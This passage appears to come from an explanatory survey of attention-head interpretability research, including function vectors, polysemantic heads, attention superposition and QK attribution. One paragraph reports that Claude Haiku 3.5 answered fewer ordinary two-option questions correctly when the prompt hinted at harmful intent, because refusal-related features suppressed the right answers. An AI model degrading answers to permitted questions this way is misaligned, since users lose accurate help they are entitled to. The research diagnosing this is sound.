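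"Successor head" is also an incomplete description. On ordinary text, producing the next item in a sequence accounted for 38% of the head's reduction of the model's loss. The head also does other things, such as completing acronyms.

### Heads that carry a task learned from examples

The same approach works for heads that carry information about a task instead of a word. Given several pairs such as "hot: cold" and "big: small", a language model can produce the opposite of a new word. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues looked for the heads that carry information about the task. Their matched prompt keeps the first word of each pair but shuffles the answers, so the examples no longer show the task.

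They first averaged each head's output over correct prompts for a task. Then they inserted this average into the model while it read a shuffled prompt, one head at a time, and measured the effect on the right answer y:

effect of head h = p(y | shuffled prompt, average output inserted at h) − p(y | shuffled prompt)

In GPT-J, they took the ten heads with the largest average effect across tasks. Adding up these heads' average outputs for one task gives what they call a function vector. To test it, they added the vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, including opposites, capitals and translation into French:

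| Model | Heads used | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 10 | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 50 | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 100 | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The accuracies cover only questions the model could answer after ten correct examples. The vector also worked outside this format. When prompted with "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J gave an opposite 2.4% of the time without the vector for opposites and 52.7% of the time with it.

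This is strong evidence that the heads' combined output can trigger a task. It doesn't show how many heads a task needs, because Todd and colleagues chose the number in advance, roughly in proportion to model size.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt compared these heads with induction heads in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads for carrying tasks and the top 2% for induction shared no heads. But the task-carrying heads had higher induction scores than about 90 to 95% of all heads in most models, so removing many heads of one type can also remove some of the other.

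Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed each type of head again, this time keeping the top heads of the other type. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy on tasks learned from examples about as little as removing random heads. Removing task-carrying heads still reduced it a lot, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. They selected the heads and measured accuracy on separate tasks, so the result doesn't simply repeat the selection test.

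Much of the apparent disagreement with Olsson and colleagues comes from using "in-context learning" for two different abilities. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. By that measure, Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads mattered more in models with over 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed in larger ones.

In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and task-carrying heads around step 16,000. Many task-carrying heads had high induction scores earlier in training, but the researchers saw no heads change in the other direction. They suggest that induction may be a precursor to the more complex task-carrying mechanism, though they did not test this by preventing induction heads from forming.

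Evidence from newer models is mixed. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) selected heads separately for each task, from 16 in the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models to 80 in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The resulting vectors mostly worked when taken from the colon before an answer, but the researchers could not use them to make Gemma 3 perform a task without examples. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) proposes selecting task-carrying heads without patching, by ranking heads by how far their output on a task's prompts differs from their usual output. It applies this method to GPT-2.

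### Do circuits stay small in larger models?

In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found that only a few heads directly affected the choice of name, although researchers often expect larger models to spread a task over more components. Some of these heads did not attend to either name. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) describes a similar outcome in earlier work on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The standard methods still found the relevant components, but the researchers only partly understood what those components did.

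Venkatesh argues that a model's type of attention matters more than its size. In Pythia models, every head has its own keys and values. In Qwen2.5 models, groups of heads share them, a design called grouped-query attention that saves memory and is now common. Venkatesh removed heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many removals it took to destroy 80% of a model's performance:

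| Model | Choosing the right name | Repeated random tokens | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | no ability to remove | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(For facts in the smallest Qwen model, the paper's text gives eight removals, not one.) The numbers do not rise steadily with size in either family, and the families differ greatly. This is some evidence that circuits do not always spread out as models grow.

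But these counts measure how easily a task breaks, not how many heads take part in it. If 26 heads form a chain, removing one essential head can be enough to break the task. The unit removed also differs between the model families. In Qwen2.5, removing one shared set of keys and values affects six or seven heads, so it may correspond to several removals in Pythia.

The most striking Qwen results may also have little to do with the tasks. In the two larger models, the critical heads for both names and facts are in the first layer. Chen and colleagues found first-layer components that contribute to every prompt, and removing these Qwen heads may similarly damage something the model needs for all text. Venkatesh removed random middle-layer heads as a comparison and found no harm, but did not report whether the models could still predict ordinary text without the first-layer heads.

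The name test was also weak because the models had little performance to lose. On average, the right name was only about 1.3 to 3.9 times as likely as the wrong one, compared with 35 times in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The result for facts depended heavily on which facts were tested. Pythia-6.9B lost 80% of its accuracy after four removals when tested on all the facts it knew, but it took 93 removals to lose as much on the easier facts that all three Pythia models knew.

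Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in training data and methods as well as attention. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of shared keys and values would require training models that differ only in that sharing.

A circuit can also stop being useful when developers train the model further. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) examined whether a circuit found before this training is a good guide to which components to train. On an arithmetic task, training worked best with circuits of about 3,000 to 3,500 components, nearly 80% of those available. Smaller circuits contained the components that mattered before training but missed others that became important during it.

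## Heads with several jobs and jobs shared among heads

Researchers at Anthropic knew one early-layer head in Claude Haiku 3.5 as a line-width head, because it helps the model keep track of how long each line of a text is. When Luger and colleagues examined it on ordinary text, they found two more jobs:

| Job | Attends from | Attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring line width | a line break | the previous line break |
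| Joining the parts of a year | "776" in 1776 | "1" |
| Joining the parts of a long word | "ability" in "interpretability" | "interpret" |

The first job also relies on heads in the previous layer that count characters. The other two have nothing to do with line width.

### Telling the three jobs apart

A head that responds to three kinds of token pair may still be doing one job. It might convert different tokens into similar queries and keys, and years and long words could both be cases of "join what the tokeniser has split". To test this, Luger and colleagues collected the token pairs for which the head's output was largest and recorded the query, key and output vectors. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three sets of vectors, the first few directions separated the jobs into clusters. The researchers had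 sorted the pairs by simple rules about the tokens, but the analysis did not use those rules, so the sorting could not have created the clusters.

They use this method to generate hypotheses rather than test them, because directions with a lot of variation may have no effect on the attention scores, and a real difference may lie in directions with little variation. But most of the examples they looked at fitted one of the three jobs, and they are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, meaning it does several unrelated jobs. A stronger test, which they have not done, would be to build a separate head for each job and check that the three together reproduce the original head's output.

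Separating the jobs also doesn't fully explain each one. Luger and colleagues give no reason why the head's strong attention within years stops at 1986. Their feature analysis missed this cut-off because it covered individual years, and an analysis of 1776 gives no information about the ending "987".

Polysemantic heads make ablation harder to interpret. Kadem and Zheng mention an earlier example from a four-layer transformer and point out that removing such a head disrupts several functions at once. The damage shows that the head matters, but not what it was doing. Ablation can also miss functions, since someone who removed the line-width head and tested only line breaking would have no reason to suspect that it also handles years.

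### A broad job that is hard to state

The answer selection head, also in Claude Haiku 3.5, is a less clear case. On multiple-choice questions, it attends to the correct option and copies that option's label. But none of the ordinary texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions, and their attention patterns gave only a vague idea of what the head was doing. Principal component analysis did not help, because the queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud.

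Luger and colleagues found that, on a multiple-choice question, the head's query feature for "about to answer a multiple-choice question" matches a key feature for "correct answer". The head uses entirely different features in code that classifies sentiment and in dialogues between two speakers. In every example, though, the key features mark some content as relevant, the query features indicate that the model is about to produce that kind of content, and the OV circuit copies it.

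The head could therefore have many jobs that follow the same template, or one broad job. The researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that the matrix maps to a similar direction. The closest matches also marked relevant content, but not specifically in multiple-choice questions. These features were nearly perpendicular to each other in the residual stream, so the key matrix brings together features that the rest of the model keeps apart. In the line-width head, by contrast, the closest matches to a feature for years were all about years.

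The researchers' best guess is that the answer selection head's only job is to help the model repeat earlier content by identifying what it is about to mention. They aren't fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples. Their description is also too vague to test, because almost any copied word could count as "relevant". With a precise description, they could check every example in the dataset for exceptions.

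### Why a head is not like a neuron

Neural networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. A polysemantic neuron in an MLP is usually a sign of this. Each neuron writes to the residual stream in one fixed direction, so if it responds to both years and long words, its output points the same way in both cases. Later layers need the outputs of other neurons to tell the two apart.

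A head can write in many directions. Suppose a neuron always writes a multiple of (1, 0) and outputs (2, 0) for both a year and a long word. A head could instead write (2, 0) for the year and (0, 2) for the long word. A later component that reads only the second number would then respond to long words but not years, without help from any other head. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can be polysemantic without superposition, but they have not determined whether this is true of the line-width head.

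The rule for neurons has exceptions too. The January 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes a neuron in a one-layer model trained to have few active neurons. The neuron responded to "it's", "and/" and phrases such as "many of". No other neuron distinguished these cases, but the residual stream still contained the tokens, so the model could make suitable predictions for each. Information from the residual stream could also make a head's jobs easier to tell apart.

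A head's dimension partly determines how many jobs it can keep separate. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) studied this in small controlled models. Singular vectors come from a standard way of breaking a matrix into simple parts, each linking one query direction to one key direction. The head had a dimension of 5 and had to handle 5 to 10 features. Most of its singular vectors still corresponded to one feature each, and the surplus features mainly shared the weakest singular vector. The head could not distinguish features that shared a singular vector, so it sometimes matched a feature with the wrong partner. The features that required the highest attention scores kept their own directions.

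A head with a dimension of 10 gave a similar result. Heads in large models often have a dimension of 128, which leaves room for many separate jobs, but real features are probably less tidy than those in a controlled model.

### When several heads share a job

Attention superposition is the hypothesis that a layer holds more attention behaviours than it has heads, with individual behaviours spread over several heads. A polysemantic head is not enough to show this, since it may do all its jobs alone. Several heads that do the same job are not enough either, because they may be redundant, like the backup name movers in GPT-2 small.

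Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2023 describes one-layer transformers trained on random sequences in which certain skip-trigrams were more common than chance. In a skip-trigram, an earlier token and the current token together predict the next one. For example, if 0 occurred earlier, a current token of 1 might predict 4, while a current token of 2 predicts 5. A single head that attends back to 0 raises the probability of both 4 and 5, whether the current token is 1 or 2. The same kind of error made "keep in bay" more likely in Elhage and colleagues' one-layer model. When there were more conflicting skip-trigrams than heads, the models spread each skip-trigram over at least two heads.

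But two heads are enough for a large number of these skip-trigrams, as the researchers explained in the July edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023). The first head attends to the current token and predicts as though 0 had occurred earlier. The second attends to 0 if it is there and adds nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the current token and cancels the first head's prediction. With an invented strength of 5, this gives:

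| Current token | 0 occurred earlier | First head | Second head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | +5 for 4 | 0 | +5 for 4 |
| 1 | no | +5 for 4 | −5 for 4 | 0 |
| 2 | yes | +5 for 5 | 0 | +5 for 5 |
| 2 | no | +5 for 5 | −5 for 5 | 0 |

Trained models did not divide the work this neatly, and each head handled some of the skip-trigrams. Still, the researchers were no longer sure that "superposition" was the right word, because part of what had looked like many behaviours squeezed into too few heads was an algorithm they had not yet understood. The same could be true of unexplained heads in larger models.

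A later toy model in the January 2024 edition comes closer to the definition. Anthropic researchers generated five attention behaviours, each with its own attention pattern and OV matrix, and trained a model to combine them into two heads. The behaviours shared the heads in much the same way that features share dimensions in ordinary superposition, but generally only when most entries in the OV matrices were zero. The model was given the five patterns and only had to mix them, whereas a real head has to compute its pattern from queries and keys. The experiment shows that two heads can store five behaviours approximately, but not that ordinary training leads a transformer to do so.

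Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found a hint that heads share a job in a model that learned its own attention patterns. Their two-layer transformer, with eight heads per layer, was given two labelled handwritten characters and had to label a third, from a set of 12,800 kinds of character. By the end of training, the second-layer heads attended to the correct label and copied it. On average they all seemed to do the same job, but their patterns on individual sequences could differ a lot, and the average weight on the correct label levelled off at about 0.8.

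The researchers then sharpened one head's attention by lowering its softmax temperature. This improved the head's performance when the other second-layer heads were switched off, but often made the whole model worse when all heads were active. This suggests that training had adjusted the heads to each other, so the best pattern for one head alone was not the best for the group. Singh and colleagues suspect that thousands of associations between characters and labels share the eight heads, but they call this somewhat speculative. Heads can also depend on each other without holding more behaviours than there are heads, for instance by correcting each other's errors.

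### Replacing a layer with simpler parts

Toy models can't show how often heads share jobs in models trained on real text. One way to find out is to train a replacement for an attention layer, made of many simple parts, and count how many of the original heads are needed for each part.

In 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, did this with multi-token transcoders. An ordinary transcoder works at one position, while this version also moves information between positions:

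1. An encoder computes which features are active at each earlier token.
2. Each feature travels along its own attention pattern, which is a weighted sum of the patterns of the layer's existing heads.
3. A decoder adds one fixed direction for each feature at the position where it arrives.

The pattern for feature f is

A_f = Σ_h w_fh A_h

where A_h is the pattern of head h and w_fh is a learned number that says how much the feature relies on that head. If a feature relies equally on two heads (0.5 each) that put weights of 0.6 and 0.2 on "cat", its own weight on "cat" is 0.4.

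The researchers trained transcoders with 100,000 features on single layers of an 18-layer model. Many features were easy to interpret. One attended to items that broke a pattern, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Features for induction relied mainly on known induction heads.

To test for superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error as the first. Its features looked worse on inspection and attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated. They call this a "moderate update" towards attention superposition, and ask readers to treat their results like preliminary findings at a lab meeting.

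The version that can combine heads has more freedom, so it should fit better even if heads rarely share a behaviour. It can also subtract one head's pattern from another's, and many of its features did attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. Nobody knows how large the gap would be in a model without superposition, so a factor of two to four is hard to interpret.

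They also found signs of sharing between layers. A sparse autoencoder trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. But both layers read from the same residual stream, so some of the same information would appear in both even if their heads did unrelated jobs.

Low-rank sparse attention goes further, because its units learn their own queries and keys. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* replaced each 12-head attention layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 of these small units. Each unit reads one direction from the residual stream and writes one direction back, and only the 64 most active units contribute at each token. For Llama-3.1-8B, it used about 32,000 units per layer, with 128 active at each token.

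Some units have very specific roles. On the prompt "36+62=", three units in Llama together identify the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 activates all three. Three other units identify 62 in a similar way.

The researchers estimated how much each of Pythia's original heads contributed to each unit, then counted the heads needed to reach 90% of the total contribution. They report in the main text that about 25% of units were spread over several heads. But in the appendix, they report that about half of the units came mainly from one head, a quarter from two, an eighth from three and an eighth from more than three, which means about half were spread over several heads.

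Neither figure is the share of behaviours in superposition. One unit specialises in induction for the word "you" and draws almost equally on two heads, but both are induction heads and may be doing the same job. The method also divides broad behaviours into many units, because each unit can write only one direction. It has separate induction units for "you", for last names and for abbreviations, although a single induction head can copy all of them. Luger and colleagues point out that copying may be easier to understand as one behaviour.

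This makes it hard to say whether a layer has more behaviours than heads. Jermyn and colleagues grouped transcoder features that relied on the same heads. They expected large groups for broad behaviours such as copying and small ones for narrow behaviours, but the group sizes varied smoothly, with no natural boundary. The number of behaviours therefore depends on how finely researchers divide them.

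One comparison suggests that combining heads brings only a small benefit. When the units in Pythia learned their own query and key matrices, the replacement left 11.3% of the variance in the original layer's output unexplained. When the researchers fixed these matrices to those of the original heads, so that each unit had to use one original head's attention pattern, the figure rose to 12.4%. This doesn't directly contradict the transcoder result, because a small difference in error can correspond to a large difference in the number of active features. But it is a reason not to treat the factor of two to four as a measure of how much heads share.

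### Dividing the weights instead

A replacement layer may find a different way to compute the same output. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tried to avoid this by breaking up the model's own weights. They studied a language model with 67 million parameters and four layers of six heads, which they had trained on ordinary text. Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple components:

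W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each component responds to one direction in its input, v_c, and writes one direction, u_c. Training favours components that the model rarely needs. It also requires that partly or fully removing any combination of the components a token doesn't need leaves the model's predictions mostly unchanged. An optimiser searches for the removals that harm the predictions most, and the method trains the components to withstand those too. About 10,000 components remained in use, with around 205 needed at a typical token.

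The method takes no account of where one head ends and the next begins. The query matrices of a layer's six heads are stacked into one large matrix, so a single query component can contribute to the queries of all six. Each head's attention score is then a sum over pairs of query and key components. A pair adds

(activation of query component) × (strength of the pair in this head at this distance) × (activation of key component)

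Suppose the activations are 2 and 3, and the pair's strength for the previous token is 0.5 in one head and 0.3 in another. The pair adds 3 points to the first head's score for that token and 1.8 to the second's. If nothing else changes, these additions multiply the token's weight relative to the others by about 20 in the first head and 6 in the second. Removing the query component removes both contributions.

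Bushnaq and colleagues found something very similar in the second layer, where the clearest previous-token head puts only about 60% of its attention on the previous token and several other heads also attend to that token a good deal. One query component and one key component, each needed at more than 96% of tokens, interact strongly at short distances in several heads. When they removed the query component, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query component had no visible effect on average attention.

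The heads don't seem to be copies of each other. Their OV circuits mostly read from different parts of the residual stream, overlapping about as much as random matrices would, or less. The researchers suggest that the heads attend to the same place but move different information, so together they can move more than one head could. They describe the evidence for this as weak.

The same query component also combines with a key component that responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words to direct attention to the most recent boundaries in the text. Some heads do this over a few tokens, and one does it over much longer distances. The clearest previous-token head also does this, so it has at least two jobs and shares both with other heads.

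A third job, recognising phrases such as "there is", is more localised, happening mainly in one head and to a lesser extent in a second. A query component for verbs such as "is" and "seems" interacts with key components for "it" and "there". The detection is rather crude, since a verb can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

These results depend on how well the components describe the model, and the description is far from complete. Keeping only the components that the method marked as needed raised the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after about a tenth of its training. The supposedly unneeded components also mattered when the optimiser had longer to search for harmful combinations. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25.3 after 160.

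The ablation of the query component is convincing despite these problems, because it directly changes the original weights and has a clear effect. It is less specific than it might seem, though, because a broad effect is unsurprising when the component is the largest in its matrix and the model uses it almost everywhere. The reported effect is also on attention, so it doesn't show how much each head's share of the job contributes to the model's predictions.

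### Is there a confirmed case?

Jermyn and colleagues reported "significant evidence of attention superposition" in 2025. A year later, Luger and colleagues still knew of no confirmed example in a real large language model. Jermyn, Luger and Joshua Batson worked on both publications, and the conclusions differ mainly because the standards of evidence do. The earlier work relied on average differences between replacement layers, whereas Luger and colleagues wanted a specific behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when several heads are examined together.

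Under this standard, a complex behaviour doesn't qualify if each head's part in it is readable. For this reason, Luger and colleagues exclude the group of heads that helps Claude decide where to break a line. They would also be interested in a behaviour hidden in the weak activity of many heads, each of which appears to do something else when strongly active.

The previous-token result doesn't meet the standard, because it comes from a very small model and the behaviour is easy to see in one head without any decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues don't claim that it does. They use the term "attention head superposition" only when a layer implements more computations than the number of heads it spreads them over, and they note that a computation can involve several heads without superposition. The second layer uses 15 query components and 48 key components with only six heads, but each head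 has a dimension of 128, so it could accommodate many components without superposition.

Attention to text boundaries is a better candidate for a job shared among heads. Several heads contribute to it at different distances, and in the clearest previous-token head it is partly hidden behind a stronger behaviour. But one head's attention to distant boundaries is visible in its ordinary attention pattern. The evidence also comes from how strongly the components interact rather than from removing the key component for boundaries. A convincing test would remove that component and check whether attention to boundaries falls in several heads at once, and whether the model gets worse at a task that depends on boundaries, such as closing brackets.

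The test would then have to succeed in a much larger model. In their announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers describe the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but the largest model they decomposed in that work has 67 million parameters.

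## Explaining why a head attends where it does

Bushnaq and colleagues wrote a head's attention score as a sum of contributions from pairs of weight components. The score can also be split into contributions from pairs of features, which researchers can compute for an existing model on any text. Kamath and colleagues developed this second method, which they call QK attribution, to fill a gap in attribution graphs. These graphs show how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the model's answer, but researchers had treated every attention pattern as fixed when drawing them. A graph could therefore show that Claude Haiku 3.5 predicted "Sally" because it attended to an earlier "Sally", but not why it attended to that word.

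### From one score to many feature pairs

QK attribution uses a sparse autoencoder to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features. For the reading position i and an earlier position j, this gives

x_i = Σ_a f_a u_a + b + e_i

x_j = Σ_c g_c u_c + b + e_j

Here u_a is the direction of feature a, f_a is how active it is at position i, and g_c is how active feature c is at position j. The constant vector b is the autoencoder's bias, and the errors e_i and e_j are the parts of the real vectors that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. The attention score is x_iᵀ W x_j, where W stands for W_Qᵀ W_K / √d. Substituting the two sums and multiplying out gives

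s_ij = Σ_a Σ_c f_a g_c (u_aᵀ W u_c) + terms that contain a bias or an error

The number in brackets depends only on the head's weights and measures how strongly the head links the two features. A pair contributes to the attention score only when both features are active. The terms add up to exactly the attention score, so Kamath and colleagues can list them by size and read the descriptions of the features in the largest ones.

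One of their prompts mentions an "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Suppose a head attends from the last "Mary" to "Sue", with two active features on each side. With invented activations in brackets and invented link strengths, the four pairs contribute:

| Feature at "Mary" | Token after "Mary" (2) | Name of an aunt or uncle (2) |
|---|---|---|
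| "Mary" (3) | 3 × 2 × 1.00 = 6.0 | 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.3 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle (2) | 2 × 2 × 0.10 = 0.4 | 2 × 2 × 0.75 = 3.0 |

Two largely unrelated pairs contribute 9.0 of the total score of 9.7. The first is literal induction, and the second matches one aunt's name with another. Kamath and colleagues found these two pairs in the real model, where the other two combinations did not contribute strongly. They also found that the query-side bias interacts with general features for names, so these heads tend to attend to names whatever the current token is. They call even this account a dramatic oversimplification. A single attention score can have several independent causes, and naming only the largest would leave out much of the explanation.

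### Choosing which scores to explain

A model computes far too many scores to explain them all, so Kamath and colleagues first work out which heads carried information that mattered for the answer. For a source feature s at position j and a target feature t at position i in the next layer, head h contributes

g_s f_t (u_tᵀ W_O W_V u_s) a_ij

The formula combines the head's OV circuit with its attention weight. It covers only one layer at a time, because the number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. The researchers therefore trained an autoencoder for every layer and traced the influence step by step. They also tried multi-token transcoders, but errors built up across the layers. With the per-layer autoencoders, the steps through the MLPs are no longer linear, so an explanation may hold only for the prompt under study.

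### Aunt Sally and other cases

Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The heads that carry information from "Sally" to the last "Aunt" attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where these heads compute their attention scores. The model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

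This required changing roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. Kamath and colleagues suspect that when some heads stop attending to "Sally", later heads start to, much like the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. When they kept the attention patterns of all other heads fixed, they had to change fewer than half as many. The explanation is simple to state but applies to a large group of heads.

They also asked how "Sally" came to carry the information that it was an aunt's name. An earlier set of heads attends from "Sally" to the first "Aunt", as previous-token heads would. These heads' attention scores come mainly from a query feature for first names and a key feature for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". But this analysis ignores position, which probably matters when a text contains several names with titles.

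Another prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Like the answer selection head, the heads that lead the model to answer "B" respond to a "correct answer" feature, here at 1945. When the researchers weakened the feature at 1945 and added it to one of the wrong options, the model's answer changed. This is good evidence that the feature guides the choice, though it doesn't explain how the model identifies 1945 as correct.

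Sometimes the important information is whether a head attends at all. Kamath and colleagues studied how a model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. They found that one group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another group does so when they don't. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention score in the first group and lowers it in the second, while "red" and "banana" does the reverse. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare, but found no clear evidence of this. The two groups of heads also distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, using a feature for numbers that are five apart.

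### Competition between tokens

QK attribution explains the score of one token, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the others. If "Sue" has the score of 9.7 from the example above and 1,000 other tokens score 0, "Sue" gets 94% of the weight. If one of the others scores 11.7 instead, the weight on "Sue" falls to 12%, although its score and the feature pairs behind it haven't changed.

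A pair can also look important on the list but have no effect on the weights. If a pair adds 5 points to every token's score, it may rank near the top of each list, but softmax gives the same weights with or without it. Kamath and colleagues can compute the pairs for every position, including negative pairs, which lower the score, but they have no automatic way to find which competing tokens and negative pairs matter.

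Negative pairs can determine a model's answer. In a follow-up in the November 2025 *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic researchers gave Claude Haiku 3.5 a set of 129 two-option questions. It answered all of them correctly, but only 48.1% when the prompt suggested that the user meant to do harm. Key features for harm and query features for refusal had together lowered the scores of the correct answers. Intervening on the query side restored most of the accuracy, which supports this explanation.

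Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, take account of competition by subtracting the average score of the other tokens. If position i can read from n tokens, the relative attention on token j is

r_ij = s_ij − (1/(n − 1)) Σ_{m≠j} s_im

Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change a token's relative attention. A token that gets more than an equal share (1/n) of the weight always has positive relative attention, because a token whose score is no higher than the average of the others gets at most 1/n. The formula for relative attention has no exponentials, so it still splits into a sum of separate contributions.

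But an average is a poor measure of one strong competitor. In the example with "Sue", raising one competing token's score from 0 to 11.7 lowers the relative attention only from 9.70 to 9.69, but the weight falls from 94% to 12%.

### Looking for a few directions in each head

Franco and Crovella also replace learned features with directions taken from the head's own weights. Singular value decomposition splits the matrix W into simple parts, each of which links one query-side direction p_k to one key-side direction r_k with strength σ_k. The attention score is then

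s_ij = Σ_k (x_i · p_k) σ_k (r_k · x_j)

The sum has at most as many terms as the head has dimensions, and computing it doesn't require an autoencoder. But any matrix can be split this way, so the directions don't necessarily correspond to anything the model represents.

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* gives a reason to expect that a head's singular vectors often match the model's features. Suppose a head should give a high score only when one particular feature is present at the reading position and another at the position it reads from. The paper proves that training then produces a matrix with a single pair of singular vectors. If the model's features are spread evenly in all directions, these two vectors point in exactly the same directions as the two features. Features in real models are less evenly spread. In a small artificial model whose features were almost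 as uneven as the most uneven ones measured in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between singular vectors and features stayed above 0.75.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the researchers indirectly tested whether directions match features. If they do, a few directions should account for most of a head's relative attention. In Pythia-160M, the researchers examined heads already known to help choose the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John, and typically found that one to four directions were enough. When they rotated the directions at random but kept the strengths σ_k, the contributions were no longer concentrated in a few directions, so a few large strengths can't explain the result.

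The count of one to four is probably somewhat too low, because it is the smallest number of directions whose contributions reach the total. If four directions contribute 5, 4, −3 and −2, the total is 4 and the first direction alone reaches it, although the others clearly affect the score. Some heads also used many more directions than others.

### Tracing the directions back

These directions can also help show which earlier parts of the model caused a head to attend to a token. Franco and Crovella look for the fewest earlier components, and the fewest directions, that explain the attention. If those components had written nothing along those directions, the head would not have attended to the token. Their method needs only one run of the model, with no second prompt for comparison. Removing the signals it found barely changed the residual stream but still affected the model's performance.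 Some of the signals produced attention sinks.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, improved the method by working with the actual softmax weights. For a head attending from one token to another, the new version works as follows:

1. It splits the residual stream at the reading position into the outputs of all earlier components.
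2. It splits each output along the head's query-side directions. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
3. It estimates how much each candidate raises the attention weight, taking the competing tokens into account.
4. It removes the candidates one by one, starting with the largest effect, and recalculates the weight each time until it falls below a threshold.

The method does the same for the key side, then repeats the process for any earlier heads that wrote the signals. Because it removes candidates in a fixed order, it may not find the smallest possible set, but the resulting circuits are much smaller than before. These are the average numbers of connections per prompt on the task of choosing the right name:

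| Model | 2025 method | 2026 method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 |

To find out what the signals mean, Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each one from the texts where it was strongest. They counted a signal as interpretable if a judge model, given only the description, accepted those texts significantly more often than random ones. 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M, and only 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models. The test shows only that a description is better than chance, so a signal can pass with a vague or incomplete description.

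The method did show that the same head can attend to the right name for different reasons. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", one of GPT-2's name movers attends to "Kelly" partly because four earlier heads have marked it as the second item in a pair. When the right name comes first, the head can't use this signal to find it and relies on more general signals about sentence structure. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-2 small tracks whether a name comes before or after "and". In Pythia-160M, the circuits depended more on the exact wording than on the order of the names.

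### Starting from a known feature

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, take the opposite approach. They choose a feature in advance and look for the directions in which a head represents it. For example, some heads in Llama 3.1-8B attend to the fruits in a list when the prompt asks for fruits. The researchers multiply every entry of the query by every entry of a fruit's key, which gives a table of products, and average this table over many prompts. They do the same with keys from other categories and subtract:

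ΔC = average of q kᵀ when the category matches − average of q kᵀ when it doesn't

Subtracting one average from the other cancels whatever they share, and a singular value decomposition of the difference gives the query and key directions that respond to the match. Lee and colleagues first tested the method on small attention heads trained with two known features. It found the right number of dimensions for each feature when the head had enough dimensions for both, but not when the features had to share them.

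In Llama, each of five categories needed only one direction. When the researchers swapped the parts of two keys that lay along these five directions, much of the attention moved from, say, a fruit to an animal. Swapping the parts along five random directions had far less effect. But some attention stayed where it was even when the category directions were swapped, so the heads must also use something else.

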